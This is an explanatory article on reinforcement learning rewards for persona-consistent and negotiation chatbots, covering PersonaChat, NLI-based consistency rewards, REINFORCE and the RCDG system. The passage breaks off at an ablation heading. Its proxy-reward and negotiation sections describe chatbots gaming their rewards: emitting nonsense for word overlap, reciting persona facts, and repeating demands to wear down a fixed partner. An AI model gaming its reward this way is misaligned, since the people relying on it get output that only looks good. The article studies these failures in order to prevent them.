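# Reinforcement Learning with Persona-Consistency and Mutual-Perception Rewards in Dialogue Systems

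## Personas, policy gradients and the reason for using rewards

Persona-based dialogue research studies chatbots that converse as a particular character, described in a few short first-person sentences such as "I have two dogs". These sentences make up the persona, and each one is called a persona fact. Between about 2019 and 2023, several research groups took small neural chatbots that already wrote fluent English and trained them further with reinforcement learning. In this training, a second program scores the chatbot's replies, and the chatbot becomes more likely to produce replies that score highly. Some groups scored replies on how well they fitted the persona, others on how much interest they showed in the other speaker. All of these scores were approximate measures of good conversation, and training on them sometimes produced replies that scored well but read badly.

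*Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts* (Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych, 2020) gives a typical example of the error that the groups wanted to fix. The persona has five facts, including that the speaker is 40. When the other speaker asks to be friends, the chatbot accepts and adds "i'm 50 years old". This chatbot was the system described in *TransferTransfo* (2019), which had come first on automatic scores and second with human judges at ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot competition. Researchers still check for this error. In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), the rubric for catching conflicts between a user's profile and that user's messages opens with an age mismatch, 39 in the profile and 22 in the message.

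The training method allows the mistake. Supervised training means showing the model human conversations and raising the probability it gives to the replies that people wrote. For one reply, training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the persona plus the conversation so far, $y_t$ is the $t$-th word of the human reply, $y_{<t}$ stands for the words before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Only words that a person wrote enter the sum. The false "50" never appears there, so its probability falls only indirectly, when some other word's probability rises. Supervised chatbots are "never punished for uttering contradictions", as Shea and Yu (2023) put it in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Mesgar and colleagues add that the loss makes no distinction between a serious error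 and a trivial one. A wrong age costs about as much as an unexpected synonym.

### PersonaChat and Dialogue NLI

Most of this research uses the PersonaChat dataset. To build it, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, paid crowdworkers to write 1,155 personas of at least five sentences, each at most 15 words long. They then paired other workers at random, gave each a persona, and asked them to chat naturally and get to know each other. This produced 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 utterances. ConvAI2 reissued the data with a larger training set of 17,878 dialogues, so counts differ between papers. To stop models from relying on words shared by the persona and the dialogue, another group of workers reworded every persona, changing "I am on a diet now" to "I need to lose weight", for example.

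In an early trial, the workers talked too much about themselves, so Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to ask questions as well as answer them. Something similar happened with the chatbots. When the researchers gave their best model a persona, human partners rated it slightly more consistent (3.44 against 3.36 out of 5) but less engaging (3.50 against 3.88). The partner's persona also became harder to guess from what the chatbot said, perhaps because the chatbot now talked more about itself. With 100 conversations per system, the difference in consistency could easily be due to chance, but the drop in engagement is less likely to be.

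To score consistency automatically, researchers turned to natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) built an NLI dataset from PersonaChat. Annotators reduced each persona sentence to a triple such as (i, have_pet, dog), and a program attached the triples to utterances with similar wording. Rules then determined the labels. Two sentences with the same triple entail each other, while conflicting traits such as short and tall make a contradiction. For numbers, the researchers replaced the figure in a sentence with a random one, so "3 sisters" contradicts "four sisters". If a 40-year-old persona claimed to be 50, that would be the same kind of contradiction.

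The Dialogue NLI training set holds 310,110 pairs. About 199,000 match an utterance with a persona fact, 100,800 match two persona facts, and the remaining 10,000 are pairs of mixed origin made by swapping numbers. "Contradiction" is looser here than in logic. "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor" count as contradictory because the same person is unlikely to say both. Each label covers exactly two sentences, so the data doesn't include conflicts that only appear across three. The better of the two classifiers that Welleck and colleagues trained on these pairs got 88.2% of the test set right. It reached 92.5% on a subset whose labels fresh annotators had confirmed, so some of the apparent errors were errors in the labels. A classifier trained on sentences from image captions scored only 46%. Even the better classifier is wrong often enough to matter when its predictions are used as rewards.

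*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) used the same data to measure how badly supervised training handles contradictions. It tested a supervised chatbot that matched the best of its day, comparing its perplexity on contradictory and neutral replies. Lower perplexity means the model gives the text a higher probability. Perplexity averaged 12.5 on contradictory replies and 36.7 on neutral ones, and when the two were compared directly, the neutral reply scored better only 18% of the time. After a sentence ending "I do not like running though", the model gave "I love running" a higher probability than "I despise running". Li and colleagues attribute this to shared wording, since a contradiction usually repeats most of the sentence it contradicts. *Will I Sound Like Me?* (2020) supports that explanation. It found that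 the contradictory replies ranked highest by leading persona models were closer to the persona in wording, but further from it in meaning, than the correct replies were.

Contradictions can also be reduced without reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues used unlikelihood training, which adds a second loss, $-\log(1-p)$, for every word of a known contradiction to lower that word's probability $p$. Perplexity on contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9, and the model chose the neutral reply 78% of the time. Welleck and colleagues left the chatbot unchanged and used their classifier to move contradictory candidates down a ranked list. On one test set, the share of top-ranked replies that were contradictions fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. But ranking requires a list of candidates. Shea and Yu object that unlikelihood training treats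 entailing replies as no better than neutral ones, and that it penalizes single words when the whole utterance is at fault. A reward can score a complete reply that the chatbot has just generated, and the score can be positive or negative.

### From a verdict to a training signal

An NLI classifier and a chatbot are both neural networks, but the classifier's score cannot be used to train the chatbot by ordinary backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how a small change in each weight alters the final score. The chatbot computes probabilities and then draws an actual word, and the classifier reads only the word. Suppose a small change in the weights lowers the probability of "50" from 0.31 to 0.30. Either the draw still gives "50" and the verdict stays the same, or it gives "40" and the verdict jumps. Neither outcome provides the slope that backpropagation needs. Song, Zhang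 and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, give this as their reason for using reinforcement learning.

The way round it is to stop differentiating the verdict and differentiate the probabilities. Seen as a decision-maker, the chatbot is a dialogue policy: a set of probabilities $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over possible replies $y$, given the persona and the conversation so far. If $r(y)$ is the reward for a reply, the average reward is

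$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

The replies are discrete, but their probabilities change smoothly with the weights. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of $J$, meaning the direction in which to move the weights so that the average reward rises fastest, is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The reward appears only as a number that multiplies something else, and nobody has to differentiate it. Nor does anyone have to add up all possible replies, because a random sample gives the right answer on average. Methods of this family go by the name of policy gradient. The simplest is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. It draws one reply and changes the weights by

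$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(r(y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $b$ is a reference level known as the baseline. Williams proved that, averaged over draws, this update follows the gradient of the expected reward.

The formula is the gradient of the supervised loss with two changes. The reply comes from the chatbot instead of a person, and the gradient is multiplied by a number that can be negative. A negative multiplier punishes the reply, which supervised training does not do.

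The baseline $b$ does not change the average gradient as long as it does not depend on the reply drawn. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) give a short proof in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. The baseline's average contribution is $b\,\nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. The baseline can still change how much the gradient estimate varies from one draw to the next. Williams suggests using a running average of past rewards as the baseline. Mesgar and colleagues train a small predictor of the reward, known as a critic. Rennie and colleagues use the reward of the output that the model gives when it always takes the most probable word.

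### One update by hand

Suppose that the policy from the friendship example has only three possible replies, with these invented probabilities and rewards:

- "i'm 50 years old": probability 0.50, reward −1
- "sure, i am 40": probability 0.20, reward +1
- "sure, why not?": probability 0.30, reward 0

The average reward is −0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = −0.3, which serves as the baseline $b$. The model gives each reply a raw score and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials. REINFORCE changes the score of the drawn reply by $\alpha(r-b)(1-p)$ and the score of each other reply by $\alpha(r-b)(0-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the reply whose score is being changed.

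If $\alpha$ is 1 and the sampled reply is the contradiction, "i'm 50", then $r-b$ is −1 + 0.3 = −0.7. The score of "i'm 50" changes by −0.7 × 0.5 = −0.35, that of "i am 40" by +0.14 and that of "why not?" by +0.21. The first line under the starting values gives the new probabilities. The other two lines give the probabilities that would have resulted from sampling each of the other replies.

| Reply drawn | Reward minus baseline | "i'm 50" | "i am 40" | "why not?" |
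|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the update) | | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| "i'm 50" | −0.7 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| "i am 40" | +1.3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| "why not?" | +0.3 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

Punishing the contradiction makes it less likely, but most of the freed probability goes to the bland reply because it was already likelier than the correct one. If the draw produces "why not?", the correct reply's score falls slightly. Averaged over many draws, the score changes by −0.35 for the contradiction, +0.26 for the bland reply and +0.09 for the correct reply. The chatbot is therefore slow to learn a correct reply that it rarely produces.

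Adding 10 to all three rewards doesn't change which reply is better. Without a baseline, however, drawing the contradiction now earns a reward of +9 and sharply raises that reply's probability, and it would take many draws of the other replies to reverse this. Raising the baseline to 9.7 keeps the table the same. When rewards are already around zero, the baseline helps little, and in the original example it even makes the updates slightly noisier.

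A real chatbot builds its reply word by word, so $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum with one term per word. Plain REINFORCE multiplies every term by the same number, so it penalizes the friendly "i'd love to be friends" as much as the false "50" that follows it.

The number of possible replies is also far larger than three. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) consider a choice of about 10,000 words at each of 10 to 30 positions. They never got REINFORCE to work from a random start, so they did supervised training first and brought in the reward gradually. Song and colleagues also start from a supervised model, as do Mesgar and colleagues. Reinforcement learning in this field therefore adjusts a chatbot that can already talk, and it can also make the chatbot worse.

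### The usual scores and what they miss

The papers judge their chatbots largely by five automatic scores. The habit persists: *PsyAgent* (2026) still reports four of them on ConvAI2 data.

Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a human reply $w_1, \dots, w_m$:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(w_i)\Big)$$

Here $p(w_i)$ is the probability of each word given everything before it, and a lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of words among which the prediction is spread. Ranzato and colleagues quote about 50 for a good model on one of their datasets and about 10,000 for an untrained one. Perplexity doesn't measure the replies that the chatbot itself produces. The chatbot that ranked contradictions above neutral replies had an excellent perplexity of 11.4.

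Word-overlap F1 does measure the chatbot's own reply, by comparing it with a human reply. Precision is the share of the chatbot's words that also occur in the human reply, recall is the share of the human reply's words that the chatbot produced, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The competition's organizers, Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), report in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* that answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like", a string of common words, scored 19.6, while the best entrant scored 19.5.

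BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts matching sequences of up to four words, combines the four match rates in a geometric mean and penalises replies that are too short. It is stricter than F1 about word order, but it is just as likely to give a low score to a good reply that differs from the recorded one. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests going to see a movie. The recorded human reply turns the idea down, and a model's reply that welcomes it and mentions a film about Turing scores zero, even though it makes perfect sense. Four-word BLEU had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.34 on Twitter conversations and 0.12 on technical support chats, and the second figure was not statistically significant. The ratings of two groups of human judges had a correlation of about 0.95 with each other.

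For Hits@1, the model ranks 20 candidate replies instead of writing its own. One is the real human reply and the other 19 are drawn at random from other conversations, and the score is how often the model ranks the real one first. Random replies are mostly off-topic, so a model can often find the real one by the words it shares with the conversation. When Dinan and colleagues added the partner's last message to the candidates, most models scored lower because they ranked that message first. Random candidates are also seldom plausible replies that contradict the persona, so Hits@1 hardly tests whether a model avoids such contradictions.

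Distinct-2 instead measures how varied a model's output is. Li, Galley and colleagues used it in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) because chatbots answered almost anything with "I don't know", a safe phrase that is common in the training data. It is the number of different two-word sequences in the output divided by the total number of words. A low value indicates dull or repetitive text, but a high value is little evidence that the responses are good. In *Promoting Diversity for End-to-End Conversation Response Generation* (2019), a baseline called Random scored higher on this measure than the paper's own generative model.

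None of the five uses the persona. Four of them also compare the chatbot's reply with a single recorded human reply, although people could have answered in many other ways.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A proxy reward is a computable score that stands in for what the designers want. An NLI verdict can serve as one (called an entailment reward), and so can F1 or BLEU. Researchers use BLEU this way, and *TensorBLEU* (2025) provides faster code for it. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not serve, or even harms, the designers' goal. The nonsense sentence from ConvAI2 came from people rather than training, but it shows that a chatbot rewarded only for F1 could increase its reward by producing nonsense.

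In an example from outside dialogue, Ranzato and colleagues trained a model to write news headlines, using ROUGE-2 as the reward. ROUGE-2 is the share of two-word sequences in the human headline that also appear in the model's version. The model's ROUGE-2 score rose from 13.01 to 16.22, but its BLEU score fell from 8.16 to 5.80. A model rewarded for BLEU instead improved on both, reaching 9.32 on BLEU and 15.1 on ROUGE-2. BLEU penalizes surplus words and ROUGE-2 does not, so padding is one plausible explanation. BLEU is also a proxy, and only readers could judge whether the headlines got worse, but the figures do show that the gain on the rewarded score did not carry over to a closely related one.

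A chatbot trained with a persona reward can satisfy an NLI classifier by reciting its persona facts, whatever the other person has just said. Mesgar and colleagues anticipated this and added scores for relevance and fluency. Another defence is the KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the chatbot's word probabilities move away from their starting values.

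## Hand-written rewards for conversation, 2016 to 2017

Before the persona systems, researchers tried rewards on chatbots without personas. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) aimed to fix two faults of supervised chatbots. These chatbots gave the stock reply "I don't know", and when two copies talked to each other, they fell into a loop within a few turns, such as both repeating "See you later". The supervised loss doesn't measure how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, and "I don't know" gives the other speaker nothing to respond to.

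### Three rewards for a good turn

The chatbot reads the last two turns, its own ($p_i$) and the partner's answer ($q_i$), and writes a reply $a$. Li and colleagues wrote three formulas to score that reply. The score for ease of answering is

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p_{\text{sup}}(s \mid a)$$

where $S$ is a list of eight dull replies such as "I have no idea", $N_S$ is the number of replies on the list, and $N_s$ is the number of words in the dull reply $s$. The probability $p_{\text{sup}}$ comes from a separate supervised chatbot. A reply earns a high $r_1$ if that chatbot would be unlikely to answer it with one of the dull phrases, so the formula is really about the partner's next turn. Eight phrases can't cover every dull reply, but Li and colleagues expected most of the others to look similar to the model, so that avoiding the eight would mean avoiding those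 too.

The remedy for loops is information flow:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_{p_i}, h_{p_{i+1}})$$

The encoder, the part of the chatbot that reads text, computes one vector $h$ for each of two consecutive turns by the same speaker. Identical turns have a cosine of 1, which makes $r_2$ zero, and $r_2$ rises as the turns become less alike.

A chatbot could raise both scores with replies that made no sense. Li and colleagues saw this coming and added semantic coherence:

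$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p_{\text{sup}}(a \mid q_i, p_i) + \frac{1}{N_{q_i}}\log p_{\text{back}}(q_i \mid a)$$

$N_a$ and $N_{q_i}$ are again word counts. The left-hand term measures how likely the reply is under the supervised chatbot, given the last two turns. The right-hand term uses a model trained in reverse to measure how likely the partner's message is, given the reply. "I don't know" scores poorly on this second term because it could follow nearly any message, so it gives little clue to which one came before it.

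The total reward is $0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$. The weights determine how much relevance a reply can lose for a given gain in novelty before the total falls. Suppose that changing the subject lowers the cosine between the chatbot's turns from 0.9 to 0.3 and leaves $r_1$ unchanged. That raises $r_2$ by 1.10, which adds 0.27 to the total. The change of subject therefore increases the total reward unless $r_3$ falls by more than 0.55. A drop of that size would occur, for instance, if the typical probability of the reply's words fell from 0.30 to about 0.17.

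### Training in self-play

In self-play, two copies of a chatbot talk to each other to generate training conversations. Li and colleagues began with supervised training on about 80 million message-and-reply pairs from film subtitles. A chatbot that mostly produces dull replies has little variety to learn from in self-play, so they next trained it with policy gradients on the coherence score alone before starting self-play. They introduced this reward gradually, starting with the last words of each reply, as Ranzato and colleagues had done.

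Only then did the two copies start talking. One copy received an opening message and replied, the other replied to that, and so on. The openings also needed care, since a bare "why?" leads nowhere. From 10 million subtitle lines, Li and colleagues kept the 800,000 that were least likely to draw the answer "I don't know what you are talking about". Conversations lasted two turns at first and five at most, with five candidate replies at each step. The update was

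$$\nabla J \approx \sum_{i} \nabla \log p(a_i \mid p_i, q_i)\,\sum_{j=1}^{T} R(a_j)$$

where $R(a_j)$ is the total reward for turn $j$ and $T$ is the number of turns. Every turn gets the sum for the whole conversation as its multiplier. An early reply that leads to a dead end therefore shares the blame for the dull turns after it, which no score for single replies could arrange.

### What the rewards changed

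Li and colleagues compared the chatbot at its three stages of training:

| Chatbot | Simulated turns | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 | 1.17 |
| Coherence reward only | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 1.44 |
| All three rewards, self-play | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 1.28 |

Distinct-1 is the single-word version of Distinct-2. The first column shows how long two copies kept talking before one gave a dull reply or repeated more than 80% of its previous turn. This rule for ending a conversation closely matches what $r_1$ and $r_2$ reward, so the longer conversations mainly confirm that the training worked as intended. BLEU fell between the last two stages, as Li and colleagues had expected, since they were no longer training the chatbot to predict the next line.

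The human judgements are better evidence. Judges compared the final chatbot with the coherence-only one. On 500 single replies, they preferred the final chatbot 40% of the time and the other 36%, which is hardly a difference, though they found the final chatbot's replies easier to answer in 52% of cases against 23%. The rewards improved whole conversations much more. In 200 simulated conversations of five turns, judges preferred the final chatbot in 72% and the other in 12%. But each simulated conversation was between two copies of one chatbot, and none of these tests had a person talk to it.

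Part of the gain came from the new chatbot's tendency, noted by Li and colleagues, to end its turns with a question. When asked "How old are you?", the earlier chatbot answered "I'm 16", and the new one answered "I'm 16, why are you asking?" Ending with a question is probably the easiest way to make "I have no idea" a less likely response, but people also end their turns this way, and the judges seem to have liked it.

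Loops reappeared in a longer form. In one simulated conversation, a speaker gives the name Daniel, the other asks how old Daniel is, and the first answers, "Twelve. What's your name?" The second speaker is also called Daniel and is also twelve, so the same three lines repeat with the roles swapped each time. The reward $r_2$ does not penalize this loop because it compares each turn only with the same speaker's previous one, and each speaker says two different lines before repeating any. Li and colleagues blame the short history their model considers. Persona chatbots trained in self-play later fell into loops as well.

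The chatbot also drifted off topic at times, which Li and colleagues attributed to the trade-off between relevance and repetition in their formula. They didn't think better weights would solve the underlying problem. They wrote that a hand-written reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and they would have preferred rewards from people. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017), with the same lead author, replaced the formulas with a classifier trained to tell human dialogue from machine dialogue.

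### Negotiation and the drift away from English

Some conversations have a score that nobody needs to approximate. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained chatbots to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and the two players cannot both get all 10. They chat, and then each enters the deal they think they have made. If the entries conflict, both get nothing. Supervised training on 5,808 negotiations between people gave a fluent chatbot that compromised too easily, so Lewis and colleagues had it practise against another chatbot, with its points as the reward. They used REINFORCE, and each word $x_t$ that the learner wrote received the multiplier

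$$R(x_t) = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r - \mu)$$

where $r$ is the number of points, $\mu$ the running average of past points, $T$ the length of the dialogue and $\gamma = 0.95$. A word 20 places before the end counts about 36% as much as the last one.

The formula does not depend on whether the words are English. When both chatbots learned at once, their language moved away from that of people. In a sample reprinted by the fact-checking site Snopes, one of them says "Balls have zero to me to me to me" and repeats "to me" several more times. Facebook, whose laboratory did the research, wrote in its announcement that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating", and by July 2017 press reports claimed that alarmed researchers had shut the chatbots down. Lewis told Snopes that the team had stopped those runs and changed the training so that the chatbots kept to English, and that there had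 been no panic or shutdown.

This is usually called language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a slow loss of grammar and meaning in chatbots trained only to complete a task. Lewis and colleagues limited it by letting only one chatbot learn while its partner stayed fixed as the original supervised model. They also made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. With both measures, perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and some of that rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

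The table gives average points out of 10, counting failed negotiations as zero. "Rollouts" means the chatbot simulates several endings of the conversation before choosing what to say.

| Chatbot | Against the supervised chatbot | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Supervised, with rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
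| Reinforcement learning, with rollouts | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved the chatbots' scores against the supervised model they had trained with. Against people it lowered the average score, with or without rollouts, although the chatbots scored higher when they reached a deal. The trained chatbots kept rephrasing the same demand until the supervised model accepted, but people often chose to walk away with nothing. People were also annoyed by messages that began with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. Some of the new tactics were cleverer, as when a chatbot asked for four books that were worthless to it, then gave them up as a concession and took both hats for a full 10 points.

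*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) later tested a similar word-by-word chatbot in 1,415 new negotiations with people. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 5.30 to 6.01, so this training does not always lead to a loss against people.

### Why a fixed partner is not enough

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, reran the Lewis code without the supervised updates. The chatbot picked an offer and kept repeating one line, such as "i need the ball". People rated it 1.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 3.8 for the supervised version. It also scored fewer points with them, 2.9 against 4.7, so the training had lowered the score it rewarded.

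He and colleagues saw the same thing in their own task, haggling over goods advertised on Craigslist. The chatbot's partner again stayed fixed. They tried three separate rewards, for a good price, a fair price and a long conversation. The chatbot's three most frequent sentences made up 81.6% of its output with the good-price reward and 100% with each of the other two. The chatbot trained for fairness in the book-and-hat game was an exception. It made reasonable offers, people accepted them quickly, and the conversations stayed natural.

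A fixed partner fails because it was trained only on human dialogue. Yarats and Lewis explain that the learner can find nonsensical strings of words that were absent from the partner's training and happen to earn a high reward. The learner can also exploit the partner by repeating itself, since He and colleagues observed that the supervised partner often gives in after a few rounds of insistence.

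Letting both chatbots learn removes the fixed target but brings back the original problem. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, point out that two learners can adapt to each other and settle on habits that work only for that pair, because each needs to be understood only by the other.

Keeping the language from degrading therefore depends heavily on the supervised updates, and they aren't a complete cure either. Yarats and Lewis found that a chatbot trained with these updates repeated a message in 12% of its dialogues. They cut this to 1% by splitting the model into one part that chooses what to propose and another that puts it into words, and applying the reward only to the first. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) takes a similar approach. It also suggests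 a fairer way to compare systems, which is to plot the best reward each one reaches without exceeding a given perplexity, so that readers can see when a high reward was achieved with broken English.

Another option is to reward natural-sounding language directly. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) did this in a translation game by adding a bonus for text to which a language model assigned high probability, an idea related to the KL penalty. The bonus reduced language drift somewhat, but the sentences still lost their intended meaning.

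Larger models have done better at the negotiation game. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself per round, then fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores. Its score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people, so its messages remained usable, although its dialogues became less varied. Much of the gain came from following the rules and reaching valid deals, which the model rarely did before fine-tuning.

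Drift is still a problem. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study models that write out their reasoning but are rewarded only for the final answer. They prove that such a reward doesn't limit how far the reasoning can move from human language, whereas supervised training does. In their experiments on school maths problems, the reasoning of reward-trained Llama and Gemma models was harder for other models to follow than that of supervised ones. There was almost no difference for a Qwen model that could already solve many of the problems.

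### Speakers without an identity

Neither the 2016 nor the 2017 reward includes a term for the speaker's identity. Lewis and colleagues counted points, while Li and colleagues compared a reply with a list of dull phrases, the chatbot's previous turn and the partner's message. Neither reward would penalize a chatbot for giving its age as 16 and later as 12, or two speakers for both claiming to be a twelve-year-old named Daniel. Researchers, including Li, were already studying consistency at the time. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) gave each speaker a vector that captured background and speaking style, but they learned those vectors from human conversations and used no reward for staying in character.

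## Rewarding entailment: the RCDG system of Song and colleagues

Song and colleagues made the speaker's identity part of the reward. They presented their system, RCDG (Reinforcement Learning based Consistent Dialogue Generation), at AAAI 2020 as the first to use NLI to improve how persona-consistent dialogue is generated. The claim is narrow, because Welleck and colleagues had already used an NLI classifier to rank ready-made replies, and entailment rewards already existed outside dialogue.

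Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, trained a model to describe video clips, using a reward that measured word overlap with human captions, minus a fixed penalty if the model's caption did not follow from any of them. "A man and a whale are swimming in a pool" overlaps heavily with a human caption about a man and a woman, but its entailment score was only 0.02. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, also rewarded news summaries for entailment, but had to scale the reward by length because very short sentences scored misleadingly high, a correction that RCDG's reward lacks.

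### Two classifiers, one reward

RCDG's chatbot is a small model made of two recurrent networks. One reads the persona facts followed by the partner's message, and the other generates the reply word by word from a vocabulary of 18,300 words. The chatbot is first trained with supervision on two million pairs of film-subtitle lines and on PersonaChat. Two classifiers then score its replies.

The first is an NLI classifier. It compares the reply with each persona fact $i$ and gives a confidence $E_i$ that the two are in an entailment relation and a confidence $C_i$ that they contradict each other. The consistency reward is

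$$R_2 = \max_i E_i - \max_j C_j$$

where the two maxima may come from different facts. It runs from −1 to 1, and a reply unrelated to the persona scores about zero. Song and colleagues tried two classifiers, both trained on Dialogue NLI. A small recurrent network got 81.3% of the test set right. The other, a fine-tuned version of the pretrained language model BERT, got 89.1%.

The second classifier estimates the probability $R_1$ that a person wrote the reply. This naturalness reward is adversarial, meaning that the classifier and the chatbot train against each other. As the chatbot changes, the classifier keeps training to tell its latest replies from human ones. The idea comes from *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*. Song and colleagues could not update the NLI classifier this way, so it stays fixed. Any human reply can serve as an example of natural writing, but nobody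 labels the chatbot's new replies for consistency.

The total reward is

$$R = 0.4\,R_1 + 0.6\,R_2$$

### Scoring two replies by hand

Suppose the persona has two facts, "i am 40 years old" and "i have two dogs", and the partner asks, "do you have any pets?" Two possible replies score as follows (the confidences are invented).

| | "yes, i have two dogs" | "no, i've never had a pet" |
|---|---|---|
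| Age fact: entailment, contradiction | 0.02, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Dog fact: entailment, contradiction | 0.95, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.90 |
| Consistency $R_2$ | 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92 | 0.02 − 0.90 = −0.88 |
| Naturalness $R_1$ | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Total $R$ | 0.24 + 0.55 = 0.79 | 0.28 − 0.53 = −0.25 |

The second reply sounds slightly more human, but this has little effect on the total. Naturalness can change the total by at most 0.4, while consistency can change it by 1.2.

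Neither classifier takes the partner's message as input. Song and colleagues tried adding it to the naturalness classifier's input, found no significant gain in accuracy and left it out. "Yes, i have two dogs" would therefore get the same 0.79 as an answer to "what do you do for a living?" Only the supervised part of the training trains the model to fit its reply to the message before it.

The formula also lets a true statement cancel a false one. "I have two dogs and i'm 50" might score 0.95 for entailment and 0.95 for contradiction, which gives a consistency reward of zero, the same as for "how are you?"

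Song and colleagues also define a consistent reply as one that entails the persona facts or is neutral towards them, but their reward favours entailment over neutrality. A chatbot that maximized this reward would bring up a persona fact in every reply, whereas people did so in 48% of replies by their automatic measure.

### Rewards for half-finished replies

Both classifiers score only complete replies. To avoid blaming every word equally, RCDG uses rollouts, a technique also found in *SeqGAN* (2016). For the first $t$ words of a reply, the chatbot writes $N$ different endings, and the average reward of the finished versions becomes the score at that point:

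$$Q(y_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R\big(\text{ending } n \text{ of } y_{1:t}\big)$$

RCDG uses $N = 5$. After "i'd love to be friends, i'm", the endings might include "40", "50" and "so happy", and the average score would be middling. If the next word is "50", nearly every ending contradicts the persona and the average drops. The policy gradient multiplies each word's term by that word's score, so "50" receives most of the penalty.

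Rollouts are slow. With five endings per word, a reply of 20 words requires generating 100 complete replies, and *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* reports that a batch of 128 examples takes about a minute on one graphics processor. Five random endings may also turn out nearly alike. Song and colleagues therefore start the endings with the five most probable next words and have the chatbot sample the rest of each. This guarantees some variety, but the average now gives an unlikely word as much weight as a likely one, so it reflects less accurately what the chatbot would usually write.

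### Why human replies stay in the training

Song and colleagues found training unstable when they used policy-gradient updates alone. They give no figures, but *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* describes the same failure in more detail. In that paper, perplexity shot up after a few hours, even though the chatbot had started from a supervised model.

In that explanation, the chatbot happens to get worse for a few batches, and the naturalness classifier becomes very good at recognizing its output. Every reply then earns a low reward. These rewards show that the replies are bad but not what a good one would be, and the chatbot has almost no chance of producing one by random sampling. With no good replies to reinforce, training breaks down.

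Continuing to train the chatbot on human replies fixes this. One way is to treat a human reply as if the chatbot had written it and give it a reward of 1, which amounts to an ordinary supervised update. In each round, RCDG updates the chatbot using the rewards on its own replies, then using human replies, and then updates the naturalness classifier. Lewis and colleagues had done something similar for their negotiators. Pasunuru and Bansal instead used a weighted sum of the two losses, both to keep captions fluent and because a model trained only on a metric might end up "gaming the metrics".

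### What each reward did alone

In the paper's most informative experiment, an ablation, Song and colleagues trained the chatbot with each reward separately and then with both.

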